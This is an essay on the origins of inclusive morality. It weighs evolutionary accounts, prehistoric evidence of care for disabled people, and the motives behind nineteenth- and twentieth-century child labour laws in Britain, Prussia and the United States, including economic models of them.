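Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), argue that evolution does not account for present-day morality. Many people believe that cruelty to an animal wrongs the animal itself, that moral rules must apply equally to everyone, that all humans have rights against their own governments, and that severely disabled people have claims on society whether or not they can contribute. Many countries also spend heavily on the rights of people with intellectual disabilities even when money is short, although a nation could raise its productivity by withdrawing support from some disabled people and children. Since the people who benefit lack strategic capacities, selection for cooperation does not explain this spending. Buchanan and Powell call this the inclusivist anomaly.

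Buchanan and Powell consider several ways of explaining away inclusive morality. Kindness that requires sacrifice might be a display of vigour that attracts mates, like a peacock's tail, but nobody has shown that it attracts enough mates to make up for the sacrifice. Inclusive morality might also be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as taking another person's perspective. But humans had those abilities for tens of thousands of years before inclusive morality appeared, and some cultures still lack parts of it. Or modern media might trigger an empathy that evolved for life in small groups. Buchanan and Powell reply that people can easily ignore empathy even at close range, since most victims of the Rwandan genocide died within arm's reach of their killers, who were often their neighbours. They also do not accept that modern equality is a return to the equality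 of hunter-gatherers, which mainly held between men of the same group.

Buchanan and Powell's own explanation relies on "open-ended normativity", the capacity to examine moral rules and change them even when doing so reduces one's reproductive success. This is probably part of the answer, but their argument from timing counts against it too, because people could presumably reflect on their rules long before they extended them to new groups. Buchanan and Powell think the capacity needs the right surroundings, and they describe inclusive morality as a "luxury good" that spreads only in favourable conditions.

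Clarke thinks they are wrong to start from a common account in which morality evolved mainly to help men fight rival tribes. On that account, protecting helpless people looks very odd. If morality instead grew out of looking after infants, protecting the helpless is the oldest part of it, and only its extension to strangers needs a special explanation. Clarke admits that this may change the rest of their argument only a little, since mothers can be ruthless to outsiders too.

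### Kitcher's account, and a reply from Persson and Savulescu

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that the function of ethics is to remedy "altruism failures", in which people disregard what others in their group want. Buchanan and Powell take him to mean that moral progress consists of solutions that benefit all sides, so that a group includes outsiders when they become worth cooperating with. In a worldwide version of the leverage account, Kitcher also argued that great inequality cannot last, because technology is giving the poor more ways to retaliate violently.

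Buchanan and Powell object that people increasingly protect animals, even though animals cannot retaliate and people still benefit from exploiting them. Kitcher suggests that domestication made animals part of an enlarged cooperative society. Buchanan and Powell also object that neglecting the world's poorest people mainly harms the poorest themselves, who can rarely cause rich countries enough trouble to make them change.

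On their reading, Kitcher's account would not count basic rights for disabled people and very young children as moral progress, because the people who bear the burden of these rights get nothing in return. This may be unfair to him. An adult who ignores a hungry baby fails in altruism whether or not the baby can give anything in return, so Kitcher could count feeding it as progress. He would still have to explain why a group would remedy failures that cause it no trouble.

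Buchanan and Powell argue that hostility to outsiders is a response to signs of danger, such as violence, scarcity and disease, and that fewer people develop it where life is safe. Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, accept this but deny that reduced hostility leads to inclusion. People who stop fearing their neighbours may only trade with them, and would be indifferent to those with nothing to trade. Persson and Savulescu add that Buchanan and Powell's theory seems to rule out full inclusion, since it treats human altruism as partial by nature. They also doubt that law can make up for the lack of altruism. Punishment can make selfish people help others, but selfish people are unlikely to approve the laws that would punish them.

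Persson and Savulescu think altruism can spread to outsiders who prove useful, and that people can extend it further by imagining others' pain and reasoning about which differences matter. People who cannot cooperate would not benefit from the first process, so their inclusion would depend on imagination and reasoning. But most of this dispute concerns outsiders, whereas a disabled child is born into the group, and groups may always have looked after some members who could not repay them. If so, this part of the anomaly is much older than Buchanan and Powell's argument from timing suggests.

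### Shanidar, Man Bac and Cova Negra

The best-known evidence of prehistoric care for disabled people is Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man who died in what is now Iraq about 50,000 years ago, aged 40 to 50. A blow had crushed his left eye socket and probably damaged his sight. His right arm ended above the elbow, most likely after an amputation, and injuries to his leg and foot had given him a limp. *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal* (Trinkaus and Villotte, 2017) found that bony growths had also blocked his ear canals, leaving him effectively deaf on the right side and probably hard of hearing on the left. He lived long after his main injuries.

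Trinkaus and Villotte concede that some of these impairments alone would not have required help. Wild apes manage with one eye, or after losing a hand in a snare. But a man with all these impairments, who might not hear a predator coming, would have been in great danger on his own. His companions probably protected him and shared their food. He may have helped them in return, since he could still have tended a fire or minded children. Some of his companions were probably relatives. At El Sidrón in Spain, where 13 Neanderthals died, genetic analysis supports the view that they were a closely related group. Kinship and repayment together could explain all the help Shanidar 1 received.

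Repayment is a much less likely explanation for the care given to a man buried at Man Bac in northern Vietnam about 4,000 years ago. Oxenham, Tilley and colleagues (2009), in *Paralysis and severe disability requiring intensive care in Neolithic Asia*, diagnosed Klippel-Feil syndrome, in which bones of the spine are fused from birth. The condition paralysed him when he was young, and he lived for at least ten more years, able to do almost nothing for himself, before dying as a young adult.

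In *Survival against the odds* (2011), the archaeologists Lorna Tilley and Marc Oxenham used the skeleton of a disabled man from Man Bac to develop a method called the bioarchaeology of care. They first work out what the person could not do, then what further illnesses the disability was likely to cause, and then what help the person would have needed to stay alive, given how their community lived. Tilley infers that the Man Bac man's care included bathing, toileting, massage and regular turning to prevent pressure sores.

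He seems to have had little to offer in return. His family probably did much of the work, so kinship may explain who looked after him. But he was very unlikely to have children, so in Hamilton's rule the benefit *b* was close to zero, while the cost continued for a decade. A more natural explanation is that people had grown attached to him before he was paralysed and that their attachment did not depend on his prospects. Their neighbours may also have thought better of them for looking after him.

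The Neanderthal child from Cova Negra, a cave near Valencia in Spain, is known only from a piece of bone from around the right inner ear. In *The child who lived*, Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) describe scanning the bone and finding several malformations. One channel was 3.4 millimetres wide at its midpoint, compared with an average of 0.45 millimetres in six other Neanderthals. The child would have had severe hearing loss and frequent attacks of disabling vertigo. Of the syndromes the researchers considered, only Down syndrome fitted all the malformations, so they concluded that the child probably had it.

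The child lived to at least six. Other researchers have identified five prehistoric people with Down syndrome, none of whom lived past 16 months. Babies with the syndrome often suck weakly and learn to walk late, and Conde-Valverde and colleagues doubt that a mother in a band that moved often could have cared for the child alone. They compare the child to a chimpanzee with Down syndrome that lived to 23 months with care from its mother and elder sister, and died after the sister stopped helping.

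Conde-Valverde and colleagues stress that the child could not repay anyone. The child's mother, however, could do so on the child's behalf. A grandmother who helped the mother was also protecting the mother's later children, and an unrelated woman might have expected help with her own baby in return.

The diagnosis also depends on one fragment from a disturbed and undated layer. Conde-Valverde and colleagues assign the fragment to the Neanderthals with 94 percent probability. *Bony labyrinth morphology reveals deep population history and isolation among Homo sapiens* describes 13 much more recent people with unusual inner ears, and this child was the only Neanderthal in the sample whose inner ear resembled theirs. For the question of care, the species matters less than the fact that researchers cannot tell from a single ear bone how well the child walked, ate or understood.

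Two Neanderthal men from south-west France are better evidence that people gave care without expecting repayment. La Ferrassie 1 spent between 2 and 14 months with a disease, probably of the heart or lungs, that left him unable to hunt or forage and eventually barely able to move. La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1 had a diseased hip and an infection that weakened him over his last year. Spikins and colleagues argue that the men's companions knew enough about illness to realise neither would recover, and nursed them anyway. But both men had been adult members of their groups for years, so their companions may have felt they were repaying a debt. Gauthier accepted that reason for caring for the old, and could have accepted it here too.

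### What survival proves

In *Can paleopathology provide evidence for "compassion"?* (1991), the anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler objected to inferring compassion from skeletons. She discussed a boy with spina bifida from Windover in Florida, Shanidar 1, and Romito 2, a young man with dwarfism who lived in southern Italy about 11,000 years ago. Researchers who saw compassion in such cases had assumed that an impaired person produces nothing, that everyone else is productive most of the time, and that people who keep a disabled person alive do so out of compassion. All three assumptions are doubtful. Tilley, in *Accommodating difference in the prehistoric past*, accepts that Romito 2's condition limited his part in his group's usual work, but he may have done other work. A group can also feed a disabled person while mocking him, or because it fears one of his relatives.

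David DeGusta made a related objection about a Neanderthal from France who had lost most of her lower teeth. According to Science News' *Care-Worn Fossils*, he found that wild monkeys and apes survive as much tooth loss and bone disease, and nobody concludes from this that other animals feed them. Trinkaus and Villotte reply that her jaw was also badly infected, which they think matters more than the missing teeth.

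The man from Man Bac is good evidence that prehistoric care happened. He was too paralysed to find his own food, so other people fed him for years. Tilley told KPBS (2020) that she now takes the existence of prehistoric care for granted, and cases like his justify that. Such cases are weaker evidence of the carers' motives. Ten years of skilled and often unpleasant work suggests affection, but the carers may also have acted from duty or fear of gossip.

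The sample of skeletons is also skewed. If a group left someone behind on a march or killed a baby on its first day, archaeologists are unlikely to find a skeleton that shows it. Trinkaus and others noticed that few Neanderthals had crippling leg injuries when they died, and took this as a sign that groups abandoned people who could no longer walk. Spikins and colleagues answer that the sample is small, and that most well-preserved skeletons come from caves that people with bad legs would have had trouble reaching.

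### Infanticide

Anthropologists have recorded living societies in which people killed some newborns instead of caring for them. In 1984 the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson surveyed accounts of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's cultures, and found infanticide in 39. For 35 societies, the accounts also gave the circumstances in which people killed newborns, 112 in all. In 21 of the 35, one stated reason was that the child was deformed or very ill. In 20, one was that the father was not the mother's husband or was otherwise considered unacceptable. About half of the 112 circumstances concerned whether the mother could cope, for example because she had twins, an older child who still needed her, or no man to support her.

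Daly and Wilson tested predictions from evolutionary theory, and the results fit kin selection well. Parents killed children who were unlikely to survive or had been fathered by another man. The results also fit Eriksson's explanation, because a deformity visible at birth makes it easy to tell who may never repay. But the survey recorded stated reasons for killing newborns and does not show what proportion of deformed newborns people killed in those 21 societies. Some anthropologists who did not mention deformity may also never have asked about it.

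Cicero mentions that the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest law code, required badly deformed babies to be killed. Aristotle recommended a law against rearing any deformed child.

The Ache feed their sick hunters and look after generous men in old age, but they have also killed children. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado recorded in *Ache Life History* (1996) that orphans were in particular danger of being killed while the Ache still lived in the forest. This is good evidence for the broad version of the leverage account, because the parents' deaths took away a child's proxies without otherwise changing the child.

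The man from Man Bac became paralysed after his community had known him for years, whereas parents who killed a deformed newborn usually did so before anyone had formed much of a bond with it. His skeleton is strong evidence that one community cared for one of its own members, but it doesn't show that his neighbours would have owed the same care to a stranger's son, or that anyone could have stopped his carers from giving up. Evidence of a general rule has to come from written law. In 374 the Roman emperors made killing an infant a capital crime, whoever its parents were, although people went on abandoning babies for centuries.

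## Who campaigned for child labour laws, and why

Officials and legislators of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries left letters, drafts and speeches about protecting working children, so their motives are easier to examine than those of the people who fed the man from Man Bac. If bargaining power produced these laws, we would expect the campaigners to be the children themselves or people who stood to gain, but if concern produced them, we would expect many campaigners to have had no stake, or something to lose.

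Children had worked on farms and in family workshops for centuries, and most people thought this normal. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle traces the change in attitudes to the rural textile mills that British owners built from 1769. Many of these mills relied on "pauper apprentices", children from orphanages and workhouses who got food, clothes and lodging but no wages. By 1800 about 20,000 apprentices worked in cotton mills, according to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*. Many had no living parents, and the mills were often far from their home parishes, so they had very few people to act on their behalf. They were the first factory children whom Parliament protected.

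### Britain, 1802 to 1847

| Act | Promoter | Main limits on work | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner | Apprentices: 12 hours a day, no night work | Visitors chosen by local magistrates |
| 1819 | Peel, with the mill owner Robert Owen | Cotton mills: nobody under 9, 12 hours a day for those under 16 | Local magistrates |
| 1833 | The Whig government | Textile mills: nobody under 9 (except in silk), 48 hours a week for those under 13, 12 hours a day for those under 18 | Four government inspectors |
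| 1844 | The government of Peel's son | 6½ hours a day from age 8 to 13, 12 hours for women and for those aged 13 to 18 | Inspectors, with official surgeons to certify ages |
| 1847 | John Fielden, a mill owner | 10 hours a day for women and for those aged 13 to 18 | Inspectors |

Peel had pauper apprentices in his own mills. His *Factory Act 1802* limited apprentices' hours and required masters to give each one a new suit of clothes every year, daily lessons for the first four years, and a bed shared with no more than one other child. It left enforcement to two part-time visitors in each district, normally a magistrate and a clergyman. They were supposed to have no connection with the mills, but were often acquaintances of the owners. The fine for breaking the rules was between two and five pounds. Parliament conceded in the *Factories Act 1833* that local officials had not properly carried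 out the arrangement.

Robert Owen, who ran a large mill at New Lanark in Scotland, proposed a law with a minimum age of ten, a limit of ten and a half hours a day for everyone under eighteen, some schooling and inspections, according to The Peel Web. Other mill owners answered that cotton mills were perfectly healthy and that idle children would take to crime, according to the Open University. The law that Parliament passed in 1819 was much weaker than Owen's proposal, and by 1825 it had led to only two prosecutions.

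Peel and Owen were employers who asked Parliament to restrict employers, which suggests concern for the children. Owen may also have acted out of self-interest. He claimed that shorter hours had not raised his costs, and an owner who has already cut hours gains if the law makes his rivals do the same.

In the 1830s the campaign became a mass movement for a ten-hour day. *Disability and political activism in industrialising Britain, c. 1830–1850* (Turner and Blackie, 2022) describes a coalition of Tory reformers, doctors, clergymen, some employers, and Short Time Committees run by mill workers. In April 1832 the Tory reformer Richard Oastler told a crowd of 12,000 at York about Joseph Habergam, a seventeen-year-old from Huddersfield. Habergam had started work at age seven, working from five in the morning to eight at night with a half-hour break. Within six months his knees and ankles were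 giving way, and his brother and sister had to drag him to the mill.

Habergam had gone to Oastler's house to tell him this, and other injured workers gave evidence or spoke in public. In 1833 factory children in Manchester presented a petition of their own to a government commission. Injured workers had some part in the campaign, although Turner and Blackie point out that the reformers focused on the most visible deformities and said less about lung disease and deafness.

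Many adult workers had a stake in the result. Mills depended on young workers, so a ten-hour limit for everyone under eighteen would probably have shortened the adults' day too. Özgür (2012), in *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act*, sets out rival theories about who was really behind the law: spinners who wanted higher wages, large mill owners who wanted to burden their competitors, or landlords whose interests clashed with the mill owners' over the price of food. Workers also disagreed among themselves. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, describes a 240-foot petition from Leeds with 16,000 signatures for limiting children's hours, and one from 735 mill workers in Salford against the limit.

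Even if the spinners cared only about their own hours, they chose to talk about children. Turner and Blackie think this made the campaign less threatening to middle-class supporters, who could see it as a matter of humanity. The economist Nassau Senior, who disliked the campaign, complained in 1837 that the spinners had exaggerated the children's ill-treatment because they knew Parliament would not legislate for adults. If he was right, the spinners were acting in their own interest but expected Parliament to care about the children. This appeal would have been useless if legislators had responded only to bargaining power.

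The government then treated children's hours separately from adults'. Its 1833 commission reported that mill children worked harmfully long hours, but it rejected the proposed ten-hour limit for everyone under eighteen. It instead proposed about eight hours a day for children under thirteen, hoping that owners would use two shifts of children to run their mills for up to sixteen hours. The ten-hours campaigners were furious, but Parliament broadly followed the commission. The youngest workers got the strictest limit, and the adults who had organised the movement got none. The workers' leverage can't easily explain this result, though the mill owners' leverage helps explain why the law did so little for anyone over thirteen.

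The new inspectors could enter a mill at any time, question children, take evidence on oath and make binding rules. For the first time, people were paid to enforce the law on factory children's behalf. Only four inspectors covered about 4,000 mills, and UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* says that owners widely evaded the Act. Parents evaded it too. Part of the 1833 commission's report, reproduced in The Peel Web's *Report of the Commissioners on the employment of children in Factories*, dealt with parents' collusion in long hours, and the Act made parents liable to a fine of twenty shillings.

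The later Acts owed more to organised workers. The blog post *factory reform legislation of 1840s* (2008) describes how the Commons passed a ten-hours amendment in 1844 with the votes of 95 Conservatives, then reversed it when Peel's son, by then prime minister, threatened to resign. The resulting Act cut the hours of children under thirteen but let them start work at eight instead of nine. According to UK Parliament, it also required three hours' schooling and fences around dangerous machinery. The ten-hour day came in 1847, after John Fielden had taken over the bill. It covered women and teenagers, and mills could not easily run longer without them. The 1847 Act fits the leverage account best of the five, although it did the least for young children.

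### Prussia and the "cannon fodder" thesis

Prussia is a closer test because the people who might have pressed for a law had few ways to do so. It had no national parliament or political parties before 1848, and neither workers nor factory owners were well organised outside their own towns. Senior officials made policy. Even so, in 1839 Prussia became the second country, after Britain, to regulate children's factory work. Its law set a minimum age of nine, limited those under sixteen to ten hours a day, banned night work and required three years of schooling before a child could start.

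The best-known explanation for Prussia's restrictions on child labour is that the state wanted healthy soldiers. In 1828 Lieutenant General Horn told King Frederick William III that the industrial districts were not supplying enough recruits, and blamed night work in factories for making boys too weak to serve. The king ordered his ministers to consider a law. The Marxist historian Jürgen Kuczynski argued from this that the motive was military, which historians call the "cannon fodder" thesis. On this view the children were protected only because a powerful man had a use for them, which makes it a clear case of the broad version of the leverage account.

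The sociologist Elisabeth Anderson, in *Ideas in action*, tested the thesis against government papers in Koblenz and Berlin. She found that reform had begun about a decade before the king's order. In 1817 Chancellor Hardenberg sent a survey on factory conditions to five district governors because he feared that people raised in factories could do no other work when the jobs disappeared. In 1824 Karl von Altenstein, the education minister, heard that a spinning mill near Düsseldorf was working children through the night. He surveyed ten districts and learned that children as young as six worked at night and that a working day of 11 to 14 hours was typical.

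Altenstein proposed a law in 1825, but every minister concerned had to approve a proposal before it went to the king, and the interior minister, Friedrich von Schuckmann, refused because he was worried about English competition. When the king's order arrived in 1828, Altenstein produced a detailed plan within two months. Schuckmann still refused, remarking that Altenstein's demanding secondary schools also turned out weaklings unfit for the army. The king asked for a law again in 1837, and his ministers did nothing for another year.

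Anderson is right that the king's order did not drive the reform, since a ruler who badly needed a law would hardly have waited eleven years for it. But her argument from timing has a weakness, because concern about recruits was present from the beginning. In his letter of 1817, Hardenberg had already named conscription and education as the two grounds for the state to step in, and the official who presented the final bill to the king in 1839 also stressed the army's needs. Anderson allows that this concern may have helped the law to pass, but it was not enough on its own.

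She also rejects the idea that the law was a concession to restless workers. A government trying to buy off the poor would have chosen something they wanted, but many working families needed their children's wages and opposed any limit on them. After the law passed, parents in the town of Sieg held a large demonstration outside the mayor's house.

### Judging what the reformers said

Officials often give better reasons than the ones they act on. Anderson proposes four signs that a stated motive is sincere:

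- **Constancy:** the person gives similar reasons at different times.
- **Consistency:** the same concerns appear when the person deals with other issues.
- **Embeddedness:** at least some colleagues or friends share these concerns.
- **Artlessness:** the reasons do not match what the audience is known to want.

Altenstein passes all four tests. In 1807, after Napoleon had defeated Prussia, he wrote that the country could recover only by developing the minds and spirits of its whole people. He had learned these ideas among fellow reformers, and he applied them to schools, the economy and child labour for the next twenty years. Schuckmann would probably have listened more readily to Hardenberg's economic argument, but Altenstein never used it.

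Artlessness is probably the most useful of these signs, because someone inventing a motive has little reason to invent an unpopular one. Embeddedness is weaker evidence, since people also repeat their colleagues' opinions to fit in. Even a sincere motive may have had no effect. Altenstein was a policy entrepreneur, an official or reformer who promotes a law without organised constituents pushing for it, but his plan failed. It would have limited children under fourteen to half-days, required a medical examination, and set up local commissions to enforce the rules. Anderson thinks it would have protected children better than the plan that became law.

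The successful plan came from Ernst von Bodelschwingh, the governor of the Rhineland, Prussia's most industrial province. In 1835 he wrote that without a religious and moral education, factory children would probably grow up to take revenge in "violent uprisings" against the people who had mistreated them. He had recent unrest in mind. In 1830 a riot over docked wages at an Aachen textile factory had ended in 150 arrests, and Germany had 136 popular disturbances in the 1830s, compared with 29 between 1816 and 1829.

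Anderson thinks this fear was sincere, because officials around Bodelschwingh shared it and because he expressed it in a letter to Altenstein, who was unlikely to find it appealing. The letter is weaker evidence than it seems. Bodelschwingh needed Altenstein to take the plan to other ministers, many of them conservatives, so he may have been writing for them.

If the fear was real, these children had some leverage, because they would grow up and could then retaliate. Bodelschwingh wanted to educate the next generation so that it would not want to revolt. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, the elite pays poor people who are able to revolt. The adults who could riot in 1835 got nothing from Bodelschwingh's plan and stood to lose their children's wages.

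Officials in Düsseldorf, who also faced the riots, reasoned differently. They said that keeping children from school violated the children's natural rights, and later argued that the law's main purpose should be to protect health. Businessmen were also divided. The chamber of commerce in Aachen asked for stricter limits than Bodelschwingh had proposed, while the chamber in nearby Eupen said that children with free time would only run about the streets and tear their clothes.

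In 1837 the Rhineland's provincial assembly debated child labour. Johannes Schuchard, a textile manufacturer, asked members to imagine small children torn from their mothers at five in the morning, and they voted 60 to 9 for a ten-hour limit. Schuchard's firm relied on people who worked at home, so the factories he wanted to restrict were his competitors. His own motives are suspect, but he evidently expected pity to persuade the other members.

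The assembly's support caught the attention of Gustav von Rochow, the hard-line conservative who had replaced Schuckmann, and he pushed the law through within months. Anderson found no clear statement of his reasons, so his motives are much less well documented than those of the men who started the reform. She suggests that rising unrest may have made ministers like him more willing to act.

The leading reformers all had aims besides the children's own good. Altenstein wanted a united and productive nation, and even he believed that moderate factory work taught children diligence and order. Bodelschwingh wanted obedient adults. Officials in Cologne wrote that crippled and neglected children would fail to realise the purpose of their own lives and would also become dangerous to society. Only the part of this reasoning that was for the children's own sake counts as moral inclusion, and the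 Düsseldorf officials came closest to it.

### Private reformers in the United States

American campaigners had to persuade voters and legislators in dozens of states. Early laws, such as one that Connecticut passed in 1813, were mainly about teaching factory children to read. *History of child labor in the United States* (Schuman, 2017) explains that Puritans wanted children to read the Bible and secular reformers wanted educated citizens. The laws had little effect, and in 1890 more than 18 percent of children aged 10 to 15 had jobs.

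In 1904 Edgar Gardner Murphy, a clergyman, founded the National Child Labor Committee, which became the main campaigning organisation. Its model law set a minimum age of 14 in manufacturing and 16 in mining, limited the working day to eight hours, and banned night work. The committee's photographer, Lewis Hine, took pictures of small children doing dangerous jobs. Viewers had nothing to gain or fear from these pictures, so the pictures could persuade only people willing to care about the children. Unions, which expected child labour to keep adult wages down, were allies with their own interest in the committee's work.

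The people nearest to the children often opposed the campaign. Mill owners in the South called it a Northern plot, although little of the committee's money came from the North. When the owner of a New York cannery tried to send young children away, angry mothers besieged him and one bit his finger. Some parents bought false papers or told inspectors that their children were older than they were. Many parents needed the money. In a 1909 survey of 500 children in Chicago factories, some said they liked handing their mother a pay envelope or buying shoes for the baby.

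Children's most effective advocates were often strangers rather than their parents. This is a problem for one version of the broad leverage account, in which children gain protection without a vote because their parents vote for it. In Prussia, parents had no such vote and many opposed the law. In America, reformers often had to act against parents' wishes.

### Strikes and testimony by children

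Working children sometimes acted for themselves. The New York newsboys went on strike in 1899 because the *World* and the *Journal* had raised the wholesale price of their papers during the Spanish-American War and not lowered it afterwards. After about two weeks, the publishers kept the price but agreed to buy back unsold copies. The boys used their leverage to get better terms of business, but it did not win them legal protection. The first federal child labour law left out children who worked in the streets.

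At least 10,000 children left work during a textile strike in Kensington, Pennsylvania, in 1903. The union organiser Mary Harris Jones, known as Mother Jones, led a march of children to President Theodore Roosevelt's summer home in New York. She chose some marchers who had missing fingers or crushed hands. Roosevelt would not see them, and his assistant secretary replied that the president sympathised but that only the states could act.

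Children had more success after a 1912 strike at the textile mills of Lawrence, Massachusetts. A new state law had cut the working week for women and children from 56 hours to 54. The owners responded by speeding up the machines, and the workers' pay fell. Strikers began sending their children to other cities for safety. When police attacked one group at the railway station, newspaper readers across the country were horrified, and Congress held a hearing.

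Camella Teoli, aged 14, told the hearing that a man had come to her house and offered her father false papers for four dollars, so that she could leave school and work in the mill. Two weeks after she started, a machine caught her hair and tore off part of her scalp, and she spent seven months in hospital. President Taft's wife was in the audience, and the story spread across the country. Soon afterwards Taft signed a law creating the Children's Bureau, which could investigate children's conditions but not change them. Schuman thinks this was the nearest the campaign came to a breakthrough, though he doubts that any single event turned public opinion.

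These children had some leverage in the strike, because the mills lost money when the children and their parents stopped work. The strike also got Teoli a hearing, but she herself could not harm or reward the congressmen who listened to her, so she depended on people being shocked by what had happened to her.

### From Keating-Owen to the Fair Labor Standards Act

A state that restricted child labour put its factories at a disadvantage against those in states that did not, so reformers turned to Congress. Woodrow Wilson had written in 1908 that a federal child labour law would stretch the Constitution too far, and as president he still thought so in 1914. In 1916 Alexander McKelway of the National Child Labor Committee warned him that the Republicans would support a child labour bill, and that opposing it would hurt him in the coming election. Wilson told Democratic senators that he would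 accept the nomination only if they passed the bill.

The Keating-Owen Act passed the House by 343 votes to 46 and the Senate by 52 to 12. It used Congress's power over trade between states to ban that trade in goods made by children under 14 or mined by children under 16. Wilson clearly acted from political interest, so a defender of the broad leverage account can fairly count him as a proxy with something to gain. But he stood to gain only because many voters cared about the issue, and most of those voters had no children working in mills.

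The Act covered about 150,000 working children and left out some 1.85 million others who worked in fields, streets and home workshops. The Act lasted less than two years. Roland Dagenhart, a father whose two sons worked in a North Carolina cotton mill, sued to stop it from applying to them. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that making goods was a local matter, which Congress could not control through its power over trade. Congress then taxed businesses that used child labour, but the Court struck down the tax too. A proposed constitutional amendment also failed.

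The first lasting federal child labour law was the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set a general minimum age of 16, and 18 for hazardous jobs. It also created the first national minimum wage and limited the working week, both of which were more controversial. According to Schuman, President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the child labour rules in the bill to make it more popular, since anyone who voted against it would also be voting against a ban on child labour. Like the British spinners a century earlier, he used sympathy for children to help win protections for adults. But most of the 850,000 children working at the time were on farms or in other jobs the law did not reach, so it covered only about 6 percent of them.

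## Economic studies of child labour laws

Economists have studied who stood to gain from child labour laws and whether the laws kept any children out of work. The reformers' letters and speeches are evidence of why they wanted the laws, but not of how much anyone gave up for them.

### Mill owners and adult workers

Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, explained Britain's 1833 Act by manufacturers' commercial interests, without assuming that anyone cared about children. As Özgür summarises the argument, the leading textile manufacturers wanted the Act because it would restrict output and raise the price of cloth, while burdening their own mills less than their competitors'. The Act burdened large, steam-powered mills least.

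Steam-powered mills relied less on child labour than water-powered mills did. Water mills had to stand beside a good river, often far from any town, while owners of steam mills could build in towns and hire adults. When Samuel Greg built Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire in 1784, the village had around 400 inhabitants, so he had to bring in workers, many of them children from workhouses, according to You and Tertzakian (2025), in *Child labour and industrialization*. Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, put children's share of the workforce in 1835 at roughly 21 percent in water-powered mills and 14 percent in steam-powered ones. Country mills would also have had more trouble finding the second shift of children they needed to keep a long working day under the Factory Act.

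But owners of steam mills could have benefited from the Act without having wanted it. Doepke and Zilibotti (2003), in *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation*, saw little evidence that factory owners actively supported such laws. Peel and Owen were exceptions.

The other self-interest theory is that adult workers wanted less competition. Nassau Senior made this accusation in 1837, and a group of economists revived it in 1989. But Senior also wrote in his letter that cotton workers had to employ more assistants aged thirteen or over, at higher wages, once the Act limited younger children's hours. Children were therefore cheap helpers to these workers as well as competitors. William Cooke Taylor, who defended child labour, wrote in 1844 that workers had expected the Factory Acts to create jobs for adult men. He thought mill owners would instead bring in untrained labourers from Wales,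 Scotland and Ireland who would accept children's wages. Both writers disliked the workers' campaign, so their evidence is not neutral. If they were right, workers who supported the Act out of self-interest had miscalculated, which is quite possible.

### Doepke and Zilibotti's model

Doepke and Zilibotti worked out the adult-worker theory in much more detail. In their model, unskilled workers can oppose a ban on child labour in one generation and support it in the next, without caring any more about children than before.

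In one economic model of child labour, every adult is either skilled or unskilled. Each new adult makes a permanent choice between a large and a small family, then decides whether to send the children to work or to school. A working child does a fraction *l* of an adult's unskilled work. School costs *p* per child but raises the child's chance of becoming skilled.

Wages depend on how scarce each kind of worker is. Let *x* be the number of skilled workers for each unskilled one, and *f(x)* the output per unskilled worker. In a competitive market, the skilled wage is *f′(x)* and the unskilled wage is *f(x) − xf′(x)*. Working children count as unskilled labour, so a ban raises *x*, which raises the unskilled wage and lowers the skilled one. Skilled workers therefore have little reason to want a ban. Unskilled workers have reasons both to support and to oppose one, because it raises their own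 pay but takes away their children's.

Suppose an unskilled parent earns *w* and has *n* working children, so that the family's income is *w*(1 + *nl*). After a ban the parent earns a higher wage, *w\**, but pays *np* in school fees and gets nothing from the children. Counting only this year's income, the parent gains if

*w\** − *np* > *w*(1 + *nl*).

Doepke and Zilibotti set *l*, a working child's earnings as a share of an unskilled adult's wage, at 0.1, and assume that small families have one child and large families have three. If school is free, a parent with three working children gains from a child labour ban only if it raises the unskilled wage by more than 30 percent. A parent with one working child gains only if the wage rises by more than 10 percent, and a parent whose only child is already at school gains from any rise.

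In Doepke and Zilibotti's model, parents cannot undo the decision to have children, so the size of their family fixes their views on child labour laws. Where child labour is legal, unskilled parents have large families, rely on their children's wages and oppose a ban. Where it is illegal, they have small families and support the ban, because repeal would make them compete with other people's children for work. Two countries with the same technology could therefore keep opposite laws indefinitely. This result disappeared when Doepke and Zilibotti assumed that all families were the same size. For some levels of technology, neither law was then stable, because a majority always preferred the other.

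New technology can break the deadlock if it raises the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, because schooling then becomes a better investment. Young parents begin to have fewer children and send them to school, while older parents still have many children at work. Once parents with small families are the majority, a ban on child labour passes. In Doepke and Zilibotti's simulation, where each period lasts six years, young unskilled parents switch to small families in the fifth period and the ban passes in the seventh.

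If Doepke and Zilibotti's model is right, birth rates should start to fall before child labour laws are passed. In Britain, fertility peaked around 1820, and the first effective Act came in 1833. Doepke and Zilibotti also compared eight American states that set a minimum working age of 14 before 1900 with fourteen that did so only after 1910. In 1860 the two groups had almost the same birth rate, 30 and 29. By 1890 the rate had fallen to 25 in the states that acted early, and was 30 in the others. Workers' support for the laws should also depend on how many of their own children work, and in the mill villages of the American South, men whose whole families worked in the mill did tend to oppose them. The model also fits the exclusion of farms from almost all the early laws, because children on farms often help adults rather than replace them.

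This is a good record for such a simple model, but the birth rates are weak evidence because states where families were shrinking may also have been richer or more urban, and may have had more reformers.

The wage evidence is also disputed. Doepke and Zilibotti rely on figures in which the gap between skilled and unskilled pay in Britain widened sharply in the early nineteenth century. Galor and Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*, cite newer figures in which the gap was fairly stable. A stable gap would remove one of the main reasons for believing the model, but it would not refute it, since the demand for skilled workers could have grown as fast as the supply.

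A bigger problem is that the model assumes a majority of adults decides, but after the Reform Act of 1832 only 13 percent of Britain's voting-age population could vote. Doepke and Zilibotti answer that unions could achieve their aims through strikes and public campaigns. They also say that humanitarian organisations were a major force behind the first restrictions, and that unions mattered most in the second half of the century. Their model is therefore better at explaining why the laws spread and lasted than why Britain started passing them. It also explains little about Prussia, where officials made the law and many working parents opposed it.

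### Employers who needed educated workers

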